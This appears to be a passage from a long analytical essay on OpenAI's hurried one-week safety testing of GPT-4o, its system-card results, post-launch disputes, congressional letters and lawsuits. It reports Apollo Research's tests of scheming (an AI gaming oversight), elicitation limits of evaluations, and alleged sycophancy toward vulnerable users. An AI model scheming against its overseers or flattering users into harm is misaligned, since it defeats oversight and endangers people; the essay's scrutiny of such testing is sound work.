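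Accounts differ on whether a week was enough and whether the work was complete when GPT-4o was released to developers and the public. OpenAI denies that Google's conference determined the date. The alleged plan for a late-2024 release and the claim that Altman himself overruled the safety team remain unproven. OpenAI says it did not cut corners, but at least one of the Post's sources thought the process had failed.

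## OpenAI's claim that it did not cut corners

OpenAI's defence of the GPT-4o tests comes mostly from two people who spoke to the Washington Post in July 2024. Lindsey Held, the company's spokesperson, gave a short statement, and the anonymous Preparedness representative gave a longer account. Neither of them set out a formal argument, but their remarks fit together into one:

1. The Preparedness team ran every test it had planned.
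2. One week was enough for those tests, because the team had prepared.
3. If a test had turned up something alarming, OpenAI could have launched an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.
4. Outside experts also tested the model extensively, and OpenAI held back some features to do more safety work on them.
5. So OpenAI skipped no part of its safety process, and in that sense did not cut corners.

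### Running every planned test

The representative told the Post that the week was long enough to complete the tests. "I definitely don't think we skirted" them, he said, according to the Sun Journal reprint. None of the anonymous critics named a test that the team had left out, so his claim holds up fairly well, though it covers only whether the team completed the tests.

But the team drew up its plans already knowing that time would be tight. Testers who expect a week tend to plan a week's worth of tests, so finishing them all mainly shows that the plan was realistic. Without seeing the plan, outsiders can't tell whether the team dropped a test while planning in April rather than during testing in May.

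Finishing a test also doesn't show that anyone had time to check the result. Suppose GPT-4o had solved a hacking task that everyone expected it to fail. The testers would have had to find out whether the model had really solved it or had seen the answer in its training data. Then they would have wanted to try similar tasks and better prompts to see how far the ability went. They couldn't have included this work in the list of planned tests, because it would depend on which result surprised them. Failures need checking too, since a model can fail a task just because the testing software broke. A week filled with planned tests would leave no time to investigate unexpected results.

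OpenAI's best reply is that it had examined earlier versions of the model before the final week. In its safety update of 21 May 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had used the outside red teamers' findings "to build evaluations based on weaknesses in earlier checkpoints". (A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through its training.) The testers could therefore target known weaknesses and compare the final model with earlier versions, which makes a surprise less likely and easier to recognise. This is a good answer for dangers that earlier versions showed signs of, but a weaker one for abilities that appear only in the last stage of training, and catching those abilities is the main reason to test the final version.

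### Whether a week was enough

The team's rehearsals and bookings surely saved a lot of time. Recruiting people, fixing software and agreeing on how to mark answers can easily take longer than the tests themselves. A team can do all of that before it has the finished model, but it can't think about the results until it has them.

The Safety Advisory Group could not study the scorecard in advance. It was warned that it would have little time, and the representative's claim that a week was enough covered only his own team's part of the work. The Post quoted nobody from the group on whether its members had enough time to study the scorecard.

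The representative was also assessing his own team's work, and people who have just finished an exhausting job on time tend to think they did it properly. This may have coloured his view even if he was being honest.

OpenAI could fairly reply that outsiders were in no position to judge, since they would not know how many tests there were or how long each one took. But that is a better reason to let an outsider examine the records than to accept the team's own verdict. The framework provided for auditors who could have done this.

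### Expecting the model to pass

The employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass the safety tests. A test matters less when people have good reason to be confident of the result, so their expectation might seem to settle the matter in OpenAI's favour.

In a hypothetical example, a careful test catches nine out of ten dangerous models, a hurried test catches only half, and both tests pass every safe model.

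| Chance that the model is dangerous, before testing | Chance after it passes a careful test | Chance after it passes a hurried test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 11% |

The figure at the top right can be worked out from 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Five of the dangerous models pass the hurried test, along with the 990 safe ones, so about 0.5% of the models that pass are dangerous. Hurrying adds less than half a percentage point of risk in the top row and almost nine points in the bottom row.

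OpenAI can plausibly say that GPT-4o belonged in something like the top row, because its text abilities were close to those of a model already on the market. OpenAI wrote in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* that "our models' own limitations" had until then given it confidence that its models were safe to deploy. In *AI #76* (2024), Mowshowitz criticized the company severely but thought its choices on GPT-4o were reasonable in context, because the model was not a substantial leap over GPT-4. He objected to the company making exceptions to safety rules without being clear about it.

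The excuse has two problems. The hurried test still leaves five times as much risk as the careful one, and the framework deals with harms so large that even a risk of a fraction of a percent is worth worrying about. Expecting a pass also changes how people test. A tester who is sure that a model can't do something will take one failed attempt as confirmation, where a worried tester would try another prompt, so a short test is less informative when the testers expect a pass.

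If OpenAI was relying mainly on its confidence that GPT-4o's capabilities were limited, it could have said so openly in May and argued that the model was much like GPT-4 Turbo and needed only a light check. That would have been a respectable argument, and easier to defend than the claim that a full process fitted comfortably into a week.

### The fallback plan

The representative described a "fallback plan" in which OpenAI would respond to an alarming result by launching an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested.

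The plan protected the public from a version that had not passed its tests. It also protected the 13 May launch date, since a bad result could change which version of GPT-4o OpenAI released but would not delay the release.

The plan's protection of the launch date is probably the best single point in OpenAI's defence, because it bears on whether leaders would have listened to a bad test result. Leaders who have to cancel a live event to act on a bad result have a strong motive to explain it away, but that motive mostly disappears if they only have to swap in a slightly weaker model.

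It is less clear how well the plan would have worked, because the representative did not tell the Post what would have counted as alarming or who would have decided. A high rating presumably would have counted, because of the framework's ban. An unclear result on the last evening would have been harder to handle. So would a late test, because the plan, as he described it, covered only bad results, not missing ones.

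The earlier version was also closely related to the final one, so if the final version had turned out to be good at finding security holes, for example, the earlier one might well have had some of the same ability. The sensible response would have been to retest the earlier version with the prompts that had revealed the ability, but the schedule left no time for that. Falling back on the earlier version would have worked much better for a problem introduced by the last round of training.

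The plan also suggests that OpenAI had an alternative in April to a one-week test or a late launch. If the company had an earlier version that it had tested and was willing to launch, it could have launched that one on 13 May and released the final version a few weeks later, after longer tests. OpenAI may have had good reasons not to do this, such as the earlier version being noticeably worse or having faults unrelated to catastrophic risk. The Post did not report how the two versions differed.

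### Outside testers and the missing voice mode

Held said that OpenAI had tested the model extensively, both in-house and with outsiders, and had at first withheld some multimedia features so that it could keep working on their safety. The company said in its safety update that more than 70 outside experts had taken part in the tests.

Seventy people is a lot, but we can't tell from the number how much of their effort went into the four catastrophic risks. Two outside organisations also tested GPT-4o for dangers close to those in the framework. METR measured how well the model could carry out long tasks without help, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested abilities that a model would need for scheming. OpenAI called their work "an additional layer of validation". Both did it after OpenAI had released the text version, so it could not have affected the launch.

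OpenAI could answer that the framework did not require outside checks before a launch, and that the red teamers, at least, had been at work for two months by then. It could also point out that it released less than it had tested. The May launch left out the voice mode, the newest and least familiar part of the model, so the test week had less to cover.

Withholding the voice mode was also a sacrifice, because OpenAI had just shown it publicly and people wanted it. The delay is decent evidence that the company would sometimes let safety work slow down a product, even if engineering problems contributed. But it doesn't show that the testers had enough time for the text and image abilities that OpenAI did release.

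### Skipping nothing and cutting corners

Even if everything in the defence so far is true, it doesn't quite follow that OpenAI did not cut corners. Cutting corners means doing a job badly to save time or money, which is possible without leaving anything out. For example, a decorator who puts on all three coats of paint but doesn't let any of them dry has still cut corners.

The employees who spoke to the Post seem to have had this kind of complaint. To answer them, OpenAI would have to show that it allowed enough time for the tests. It could say, for example, how many times the testers rechecked a puzzling result, or how many days the Safety Advisory Group had to review the scorecard. Neither Held nor the representative gave such details.

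Some critics disputed even that OpenAI had completed every step. Mowshowitz, drawing on another writer's analysis, concluded that the company had not kept the framework's commitments on GPT-4o and had not admitted it. Doubts about whether OpenAI fine-tuned the model for its tests also support this view, although the evidence for them is thin.

### What OpenAI conceded

Both people who defended the tests also made concessions. Held acknowledged that the launch was stressful and said that OpenAI had committed to allocating more time in future. The representative, whose team had resolved not to do it again, said that the company was "rethinking our whole way of doing it".

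None of this strictly contradicts the defence. OpenAI may have planned poorly and worn out its staff but still tested the model properly, and a resolution to work differently next time is not an admission that the testing was inadequate. The representative probably meant something like this, since he recalled the team's resolution just after acknowledging how intense the process had been.

OpenAI's remedy casts doubt on its claim that it did not cut corners. If exhaustion had been the only problem, the company could have promised to hire more testers, but it promised more time. In its update of 21 May, eight days after the launch, OpenAI wrote that it would need to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches". This was well before the Post's story, and journalists had not yet reported the one-week test, though Leike's resignation had already drawn attention to the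 company's safety work.

OpenAI said it would need the extra time on the way to its next frontier model, along with better security against hackers working for governments. It also wrote that its existing approach had allowed it to deploy safe models "at the current level of capability". On this account, a week was enough for GPT-4o but would not be enough for a stronger model. That position is coherent, but a company that knew its tests had been too rushed and didn't want to say so a week after the launch would have written roughly the same thing.

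The representative's remarks count slightly against OpenAI's claim that it cut no corners. When he said that this was "just not the best way to do it", he was talking about GPT-4o, not a future model. The natural reading is that he thought the tests were good enough but worse than they should have been. This fits with the claim that his team finished its tests, but it fits poorly with OpenAI's claim, unless cutting corners means only leaving something out.

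OpenAI's promise did not specify how many days it would add, what it would add them to, or which launches were major, so eight days of testing next time would arguably have kept it. The company made a more concrete change later in May, when it announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), the committee oversees major releases and can delay one "until safety concerns are resolved". That authority goes beyond anything the beta framework spelled out for the weeks before a launch. But it helps only if someone finds the concern in time, and the update includes no minimum period for testing.

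### The senators' letter and the reply

On 22 July 2024, ten days after the Post's story, U.S. Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King (2024) wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They asked twelve questions, some with several parts, and requested answers by 13 August. They wrote that the public had to be able to trust the company's "governance structure and safety testing" and "its fidelity to its public promises".

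The senators listed the Post's article among the reports that prompted their letter. They cited it again beside their seventh question, on whether OpenAI lets independent experts test its systems before release. This was an odd use of the article, which was mainly about how little time OpenAI's own staff had for testing. The senators' other questions on testing were about the future role of independent experts, government agencies' early access to the next model, and documents showing how OpenAI planned to meet its White House commitments. They did not ask how long the GPT-4o tests had taken, who had set the date or what would have happened after a bad result.

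Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied the following week that the company was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process", according to *OpenAI Open to Federal Safety Testing*. Mowshowitz went through the reply question by question and found that OpenAI clearly said yes to letting independent experts test its systems before release, and also said it planned to involve them in future. OpenAI did not commit in the letter to giving government agencies its next model. It described the White House commitments with pride but did not explain how it would meet them.

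Otherwise, OpenAI mostly listed its existing arrangements, including the Preparedness Framework. It said it had held back two other products, its Voice Engine and the video generator Sora, at least partly out of concern for safety. Mowshowitz credited the company for this but noted that the concerns were everyday ones and that there were also practical reasons to wait. His account of the reply includes no explanation of the test week. OpenAI can hardly be blamed for this, since nobody had asked about it, but the company passed up an easy chance to defend its tests in detail.

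The senators had also asked about a promise from July 2023, when OpenAI announced the Superalignment team and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". A year later, OpenAI replied that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Mowshowitz called this a lie. At the least, it is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which was about controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI reinterpreted that promise even though it included a number and a purpose. Its promise of more testing time is easier to reinterpret because it included no number.

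Another senator, Chuck Grassley, wrote to the company separately on 1 August about its nondisclosure agreements and also raised the Post's report on GPT-4o. Grassley was concerned that the agreements might be "stifling your employees from making protected disclosures" to regulators. If he was right, the people who had run the tests had little chance to contradict what OpenAI told the government about them.

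Altman was more forthcoming in public about early government access than OpenAI had been in its letter. He posted on X that the company was working with the US AI Safety Institute on an agreement to give the institute early access to its next foundation model, according to VentureBeat's *Next OpenAI model will first undergo safety checks by U.S. government* (2024). Mowshowitz warned that working on an agreement is not the same as having one. OpenAI announced the agreement on 29 August, and reported in its 2025 update that the institute and its British counterpart had since evaluated o1-preview and o1.

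## What the tests found, and when the results appeared

On launch day, OpenAI announced only that GPT-4o did not score above medium in any of the framework's four categories. It published the individual ratings and the tests behind them in the *GPT-4o System Card* on 8 August 2024. By then a small group of users already had the new voice mode, and much of the card is about voice. In its 2025 announcement of the updated framework, OpenAI promised to keep publishing such results "with each frontier model release, just as we've done for GPT‑4o", although the GPT-4o results had come out 87 days after the launch.

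OpenAI wrote in the system card that its Safety Advisory Group recommended rating GPT-4o, before safeguards, as borderline medium risk for persuasion and low risk in every other category. That made the model medium risk overall, which was low enough for release, since safeguards shouldn't make a model more dangerous.

### Hacking

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's hacking ability on 172 tasks from high-school, college and professional "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants search deliberately vulnerable computer systems for a hidden piece of text. GPT-4o had ten attempts at each task and could use a standard set of hacking tools up to 30 times per attempt. It solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones.

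GPT-4o's 1% score on the professional tasks represents at most one or two solved tasks, since there were only 172 tasks in all. It probably scored higher there than on the college tasks, where it solved none, through luck or because a professional task was unusually easy.

According to OpenAI, the model often began sensibly and could correct mistakes in its code, but then it stuck with a strategy that wasn't working, missed the key insight or printed files so large that they filled its working memory. The last problem was partly due to the test's tools, since better ones could have trimmed the files. A critic who reviewed the card on its release thought the set-up sounded good but wondered whether stronger tools and prompts would have raised the score. The critic also wanted OpenAI to share at least a sample of the tasks, as Google DeepMind had done with its own.

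Even so, the low rating seems justified, because a model that fails four-fifths of high-school-level tasks after ten tries is far from being able to break into well-defended systems.

### Biological threats

To test for biological risk, OpenAI had experts and novices answer questions about creating a biological threat. It randomly assigned each person one of three sources of help: the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only version of GPT-4o trained to answer dangerous questions. The questions covered five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. OpenAI designed them with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work.

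OpenAI gave the pass rates only in a chart and did not discuss how much the model had helped. The critic thought the chart showed that GPT-4o clearly improved people's answers, and was puzzled that novices did about as well as experts. If the experts' training made so little difference, the questions may not have measured the skills that hold real attackers back.

A clear improvement is consistent with a low rating, because OpenAI said GPT-4o did not help enough to reach medium. But the card doesn't specify how much help would have been enough, so outsiders can't check the rating against the chart.

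In a separate automated test, GPT-4o answered questions about laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. It got 69% right when the testers took its most common answer from ten attempts. OpenAI gave no human score for comparison, which makes the figure hard to interpret. OpenAI also described no tests for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, although the framework puts them in the same category as biological threats.

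### Persuasion

In the text study, OpenAI tested whether reading an article by GPT-4o or chatting with it moved people's political opinions further than reading an article by a professional writer. The topics in the card's chart are abortion, the minimum wage and immigration. Overall, GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the writers, but it did better in three of the twelve comparisons.

Whether three out of twelve is impressive depends on how OpenAI counted. If it counted any lead as a win, a model only as good as the writers would win about six by chance, so three would be a poor result. If it counted only clear wins, three is quite a lot. OpenAI wrote that it had fixed the rating thresholds in advance, which is good practice because it prevents anyone from changing them to suit the result, but it did not publish them. By those thresholds, text "marginally crossed into medium risk".

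The voice study was larger, with more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. Participants heard a recorded clip or had a spoken conversation, with either GPT-4o or a person on the other end. OpenAI then measured the shift in their hypothetical party preferences, and measured it again a week later. The web edition of the card gives these effects:

| What participants heard | Effect at once | Effect a week later |
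|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Conversation with a person | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| Clip voiced by GPT-4o | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Clip voiced by a person | 7.82% | 1.19% |

Conversations with GPT-4o had 65% of the effect on listeners' opinions that conversations with humans had, and its audio clips had 78% of the effect of human clips. After a week, most of the effect had disappeared for both GPT-4o and the human speakers. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from GPT-4o's voice as low.

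These studies are among the most careful in the card, but they compare the model with a single article, clip or conversation. The framework's example of high risk was a "country-wide change agent", and it's hard to see what result in a study like this would show that a model had become one. OpenAI presumably specified such a result in its thresholds, which it did not publish.

### Autonomy

In one autonomy task, GPT-4o had to load another language model onto a rented cloud server and make it available over the internet. In another, it had to build the kind of gateway to OpenAI's own models that would be useful for fraud. It completed none of the full tasks in 100 trials. If the trials were independent, its true success rate under these test conditions was probably below 3%, because a model with a 3% rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 trials.

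GPT-4o managed many of the individual steps, such as logging into a remote machine, but wasted a lot of time on simple mistakes. In a few trials, the automated marking passed its work, and people discovered that it had failed only when they examined what it had done. In one case, it had started the right kind of web server, but the server never ran the language model. The score of zero therefore depended on people reading the records, which is slow and hard to fit into a busy week.

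OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4o could do AI research. On coding questions from OpenAI's own job interviews, it got 63% right on the first attempt, according to the card's web edition, and solved 95% at least once in 100 attempts. It solved 19% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bugs in software projects. On a selection of machine-learning engineering tasks from METR, it failed all ten trials. The last two results are more relevant because the interview questions are short and self-contained, unlike real research.

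### How hard OpenAI pushed the model

The model failed most of these tests, so the results depend heavily on how well the testers drew out its abilities. OpenAI wrote that it had tried various methods to do this, "including custom training where relevant". The critic saw no mention of fine-tuning in the card and thought it unclear whether much better prompts and tools would have raised the persuasion and autonomy scores.

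The criticism goes too far on fine-tuning. The research-only model in the biology trial was a specially trained version of GPT-4o, so OpenAI did at least some of what its framework promised. But a worst-case test would need training on virology to make the model more skilled, as well as training to stop it from refusing. For the other three categories, the card contains only the general phrase about custom training, and OpenAI itself decided where such training was relevant.

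METR studied how much its own improvements to AI agents raised their scores. It thought testers could probably do significantly better, especially with access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or a more flexible way to fine-tune it. It also warned that its practice tasks may have suited GPT-4 agents unusually well and so exaggerated the gains. OpenAI had GPT-4o's weights, so it was better placed than any outsider to find out how much the model could do.

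OpenAI's later testing of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, is a better example of what its promise could involve. Before releasing the model, OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker might, to see whether it could reach a high rating in biology or cybersecurity. The work took a lot of resources, and outside assessors reviewed the method. OpenAI had a stronger reason to do this for gpt-oss, because nobody can stop an attacker from retraining a model once its weights are public.

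Doubts about elicitation matter least for GPT-4o's hacking and autonomy results, because the scores were so low that better methods would have had to raise them a great deal to change the findings. The doubts matter more in biology, where the model seems to have helped people, and in persuasion, where it had already crossed one threshold.

### What outside testers did

More than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries tested GPT-4o. OpenAI divided their work into four phases:

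| Phase | People | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions that took in text and audio |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards, which also took in images |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions and release candidates, with better safeguards |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in live voice conversations on an iPhone |

In its safety update of 21 May, OpenAI had put the number at more than 70. The two figures are compatible, because red teaming went on until late June and more people could have joined. The first two phases had at most 40 people between them, so OpenAI must have already started the third to reach 70 by May. The red teamers had therefore probably seen fairly mature versions of the model by the launch.

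OpenAI asked the testers to concentrate on the dangers of speech. They mostly examined everyday harms, such as bias, privacy violations, fraud and self-harm. Self-harm became central to the later lawsuits. The testers found, for example, that people could get the model to voice conspiracy theories, and worried that these would be more convincing when spoken with emotion than when written. During testing, the model also occasionally began imitating the user's voice. OpenAI added a filter that ends the conversation when this happens.

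In the card's tests of the voice mode, an early version of GPT-4o correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice 83% of the time, and the released version did so 98% of the time. When asked to guess a speaker's intelligence, accent or other traits, the early version responded properly 60% of the time and the released version 84%. OpenAI did not date the early version, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from safety work during the summer's delay.

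After the launch, METR gave a simple agent built on GPT-4o dozens of long tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research, and compared it with people working under different time limits. It found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4, according to the system card.

Apollo Research, which also tested the model after the launch, defines scheming as an AI gaming the mechanisms people use to oversee it. In its tests, GPT-4o was strong at answering questions about what other people believe and moderately good at answering questions about itself. It was weak at applying such knowledge, for instance by noticing that it could not solve a task without modifying itself. Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, though it had made only a modest effort to draw out the model's full abilities.

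Both findings support OpenAI's low rating for autonomy, and both come from organisations that had not set the launch date.

### Which results existed on 13 May

OpenAI tested throughout development and did "a final sweep before model launch", according to the card. The sweep was presumably the test week. The hacking, biology, text persuasion and autonomy tests therefore probably took place before 13 May, at least in some form. The Sun Journal reprint reports that the Preparedness team had booked human evaluators in several cities, and the biology trial is the most likely reason. But OpenAI did not date any individual result.

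The date on the card is also weak evidence of when the results appeared, because OpenAI seems to have revised the card without changing the date. The web edition and the PDF are both dated 8 August but give different figures. METR's assessment has 77 tasks in the web edition and 86 in the PDF. In a test of whether the model avoids unsafe answers, the scores are 99% for text and 100% for audio in the web edition, and 95% and 93% in the PDF.

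The coding benchmark also differs between the web version and the PDF. The web version lists SWE-bench, which researchers released in October 2023, so OpenAI could have used it by May. The PDF lists SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up selection of the same tasks. OpenAI published that selection on 13 August 2024, five days after the date on the PDF. The score is 19% in both. OpenAI may have run the test on an unpublished draft of the new benchmark and corrected the label afterwards, or it may have run the test again later. Either way, the 19% is not firm evidence of what OpenAI knew at the launch.

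The voice persuasion study is easier to date. If the test week began around 6 May, OpenAI did not have time to survey people, survey them again a week later and analyse the answers before launching on 13 May. It might have begun the study earlier with an unfinished model, but it more likely completed the study during the summer. This did not breach the framework, because the May launch did not include voice.

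| Result | Did OpenAI have it by 13 May? |
|---|---|
| No category above medium | Yes, it announced this at the launch |
| Hacking, biology, text persuasion and main autonomy tests | Probably, though perhaps not with the final numbers |
| SWE-bench score | Unclear |
| Voice persuasion, including the follow-up | Probably not |
| Red teaming, early phases | Yes |
| Red teaming, live voice phase | Probably not; it ended in late June at the latest |
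| METR and Apollo assessments | No |

There is some evidence that testers were still collecting or checking data at the launch. If so, the Safety Advisory Group would have seen different numbers in May from those that OpenAI published in August.

### The later persuasion result

In September 2024, the Wall Street Journal published *The Reason So Many Senior Executives Are Leaving OpenAI* (Seetharaman, 2024), based on interviews with current and former employees and people close to the company. Like Fortune, it reported nine days of testing and 20-hour days. According to the Journal, researchers had to do more thorough tests than they first planned, had no time to double-check their work, and based their preliminary finding that GPT-4o was safe on incomplete data.

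People familiar with the project said that a further analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. The team told senior executives and worked on a fix. Some employees were frustrated because they thought they could have dealt with the problem before the model reached users if they'd had more time.

OpenAI's spokeswoman told Seetharaman that a flaw in the methodology had wrongly raised the risk indicators, and that the company "continues to be confident in 4o's medium risk assessment". OpenAI gave Kahn and colleagues much the same answer a few days later. It therefore accepts that someone tested the model after the launch and got a higher rating, but disputes whether that rating was right.

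The Journal did not specify which threshold the model had exceeded. According to a source who spoke to Kahn and colleagues, a safety researcher had told others at OpenAI that GPT-4o "might actually present a 'high' risk". OpenAI's reply fits this account, because the company would not have needed to defend a medium rating against a result that was also medium.

If the high rating was right, OpenAI broke its own rules by releasing the model. Safeguards could in theory have lowered the risk to medium, but persuasion is difficult to guard against because a chatbot can hardly refuse every request for a convincing essay. OpenAI would not have broken the rules knowingly, because its rating on launch day was medium. But that doesn't answer the employees who had wanted more time, because they were complaining that nobody had checked the work behind that rating.

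I think the flaw is a believable explanation, because these studies are so sensitive to their design. A dull human article in the comparison, for example, would make any model look good. The text study in the card also found GPT-4o roughly on a par with professional writers, which is well short of the framework's description of high risk. But the same sensitivity casts doubt on the first result, which testers reached in a hurry and from incomplete data. People also tend to look harder for mistakes in results they don't like. Neither Seetharaman nor Kahn and colleagues reported what the flaw was, and without knowing that, outsiders have no good reason to trust one analysis much more than the other.

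The fix is also hard to explain, because a faulty measurement doesn't require a change to the model. The team may have started changing the model as a precaution before anyone found the flaw, or it may have fixed the test instead.

The system card mentions no higher result. If the later analysis came before 8 August, OpenAI left it out, presumably because it had already rejected the result. Companies needn't publish every botched test, but readers of a rating that OpenAI itself called borderline would have wanted to know about this one. If the analysis came afterwards, the card was complete when OpenAI published it. OpenAI could still have added a note to the PDF, which it seems to have revised after 13 August.

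Persuasion may be a bad subject for a test that decides a launch. When OpenAI dropped it from the framework in April 2025, an AI safety researcher from outside the company told Fortune (2025) that the risk is hard to evaluate before release and that OpenAI could reasonably deal with it through its terms of service. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the change was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. OpenAI has since brought the risk back in another form, with "harmful manipulation" among the risk tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

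### Whether a harmless release justifies a hurried test

OpenAI also defended the medium rating by telling Kahn and colleagues that GPT-4o "has been safely used by hundreds of millions of people" since its launch, and that this gave the company "confidence in its risk assessment".

This argument about the model has some force. If GPT-4o had been able to guide amateurs through making a bioweapon, its many users would have had months to find out. The argument is weakest for persuasion, the one category in dispute, because OpenAI would have no simple way to notice if a chatbot shifted many people's political opinions by a few points. The word "safely" also covers only harms that someone has looked for. Families have since sued OpenAI over deaths that they blame partly on GPT-4o, and the framework's four categories did not cover the conversations involved.

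The absence of harm after a release is almost no evidence that the testing was careful, because nearly all such models turn out fine whatever the company does. In the earlier example, a model's 1% chance of being dangerous falls to 0.1% after a careful test and 0.5% after a hurried one. Suppose that every dangerous model causes visible harm, and that an observer starts out thinking the two kinds of test equally likely. A harmless release is 99.9% likely after the careful test and 99.5% likely after the hurried one, so when no harm follows, the observer's estimate that the test was careful should rise only from 50% to 50.1%.

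A model's good safety record can justify lighter testing of the next model if the two are much alike. OpenAI may have reasoned roughly this way about GPT-4o, after more than a year of public experience with GPT-4. But the record has to exist before the launch, and on 13 May OpenAI had no experience of hundreds of millions of people using GPT-4o. It had to decide based on whatever testing was finished by then.

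## What the lawsuits claim about the test week

Families who blame ChatGPT for a death, and later a state government, have cited the test week as evidence that OpenAI put speed ahead of safety. They repeat much of the Post's story and add new claims, chiefly that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Their cases concern suicide, delusions and emotional dependence, but the tests in the Post's story concerned catastrophic risks, so proving that OpenAI rushed those tests would not explain why anyone came to harm.

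### Who sued

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their law firm, Edelson PC, later revised the suit in a *First Amended Complaint*, which has a section on the GPT-4o launch headed "The Seven-Day Safety Review That Failed Adam". The family alleges that OpenAI built the model to make people emotionally dependent on it. They cite GPT-4o's memory for personal details, its humanlike displays of empathy and its tendency to flatter users and agree with them (sycophancy).

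Other families and users filed seven more suits on 6 November 2025, four of them over suicides. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused the mental illness and suicide of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o. The lawyers in the seven suits also alleged that OpenAI squeezed months of testing into a week to beat Google. The Carrier and Lines suits followed in June 2026, and the Carrier complaint repeats the claim about Altman.

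Florida was the first state to sue, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) covers the GPT-4o launch in several paragraphs, some of which match the Raine complaint almost word for word.

Eight more states sued on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but shared lawyers and long passages of text, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. Bernard and Hendrix also describe a broad accusation that the company has hurried from one release to the next without enough testing. That accusation could include GPT-4o but doesn't depend on it, whereas Florida's suit relies directly on the test week.

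### From one week to "months of testing"

The Raines allege that OpenAI "compressed months of planned safety evaluation into just one week, according to reports". The Post reported the one week of testing, but not that OpenAI had planned months of it. That part of the claim seems to rest on the family's unproven allegation that the company first meant to launch GPT-4o later in 2024.

Florida changed the claim again, contrasting the week with "the months of testing required". The Preparedness Framework required no minimum testing time. Florida may have meant only that a model handling text, images and sound needs months of testing, which is a defensible opinion, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI broke a rule. Both versions also omit the red teamers, who had been testing GPT-4o since early March.

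The lawyers write in both complaints that the framework required evaluation by "post-PhD professionals and third-party auditors for high-risk systems". This resembles the Post's loose description of the framework. Even if the lawyers' claim were accurate, it would not help the plaintiffs much, because OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium risk. They would first have to show that the rating was wrong, perhaps with the later persuasion analysis the Wall Street Journal reported.

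The filings can also make it seem that there are more witnesses than there are. The Raines and Florida both repeat the remark about the launch party, which came from one anonymous person whom the Post identified only as familiar with the matter. The Raines attribute it to "an OpenAI employee", while Florida cites a Futurism article that repeated it on 13 July 2024, the day after the Post published its story.

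Florida adds in a footnote that the rushed review "led to Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leaving OpenAI", and the Raines say it "triggered an immediate exodus" of safety researchers. The timing is consistent with these claims, but Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders since before the launch, so the review was at most the last of several reasons he left.

### The claim that Altman overruled his staff

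The Raines allege that safety staff demanded more time for red teaming and "Altman personally overruled them". Florida's complaint uses nearly the same sentence. Neither complaint cites a source for the claim, and Florida's next footnote is for the remark about the party.

The Post did not report any such order, and Fortune's source said it was Murati who refused. The decision may still have been Altman's ultimately, if Hao is right about who imposed the schedule. But "personally overruled" suggests that he heard a request from the testers and turned it down, and neither Fortune's account nor the summary of Hao's book describes that.

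The mention of red teaming is also puzzling. Outside red teamers kept working until late June, so OpenAI did not cut their work short in May. If the allegation is true, Altman presumably refused to allow more time before the launch.

The Raines allege everything outside their own experience "upon information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use for things they believe but did not witness. Florida uses it too. Lawsuits often start this way because the company holds the documents and the plaintiffs can demand them only later. The missing source therefore doesn't suggest that the lawyers invented the claim, and they may have evidence they chose not to cite. But repeating the claim in several complaints without a source doesn't make it more likely to be true.

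Edelson PC also accuses people it cannot yet name. It alleges that OpenAI employees "overrode recommendations to delay launch for safety reasons", and that investors pressed the company to release GPT-4o early, knowing this would shorten the tests. The Post reported neither a recommendation to delay nor any pressure from investors.

### Tests for catastrophes and tests for harm to users

None of the four risk categories in the Preparedness Framework covered self-harm, emotional dependence or sycophancy. The Raines' lawyers correctly say the Preparedness team "evaluates catastrophic risks", but they still quote its representative's admission that the timing was "squeezed" to help explain how GPT-4o failed a teenager.

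| | Preparedness Framework tests | Tests for harm to users |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | The model helps someone harm many people, or acts beyond human control | The model worsens a person's crisis or makes that person dependent on it |
| A suitable test | Hacking tasks, questions about biological threats, surveys of political opinion | Long simulated conversations with a distressed user, studies of how people's use changes over months |
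| When the problem tends to show | Within a single task | After many messages |

Persuasion is the category closest to the lawsuits' claims, but OpenAI's studies measured whether GPT-4o could change people's minds about subjects such as the minimum wage. A sycophantic model affirms what people already believe, so it could score low on persuasion and still be dangerous to someone with delusions.

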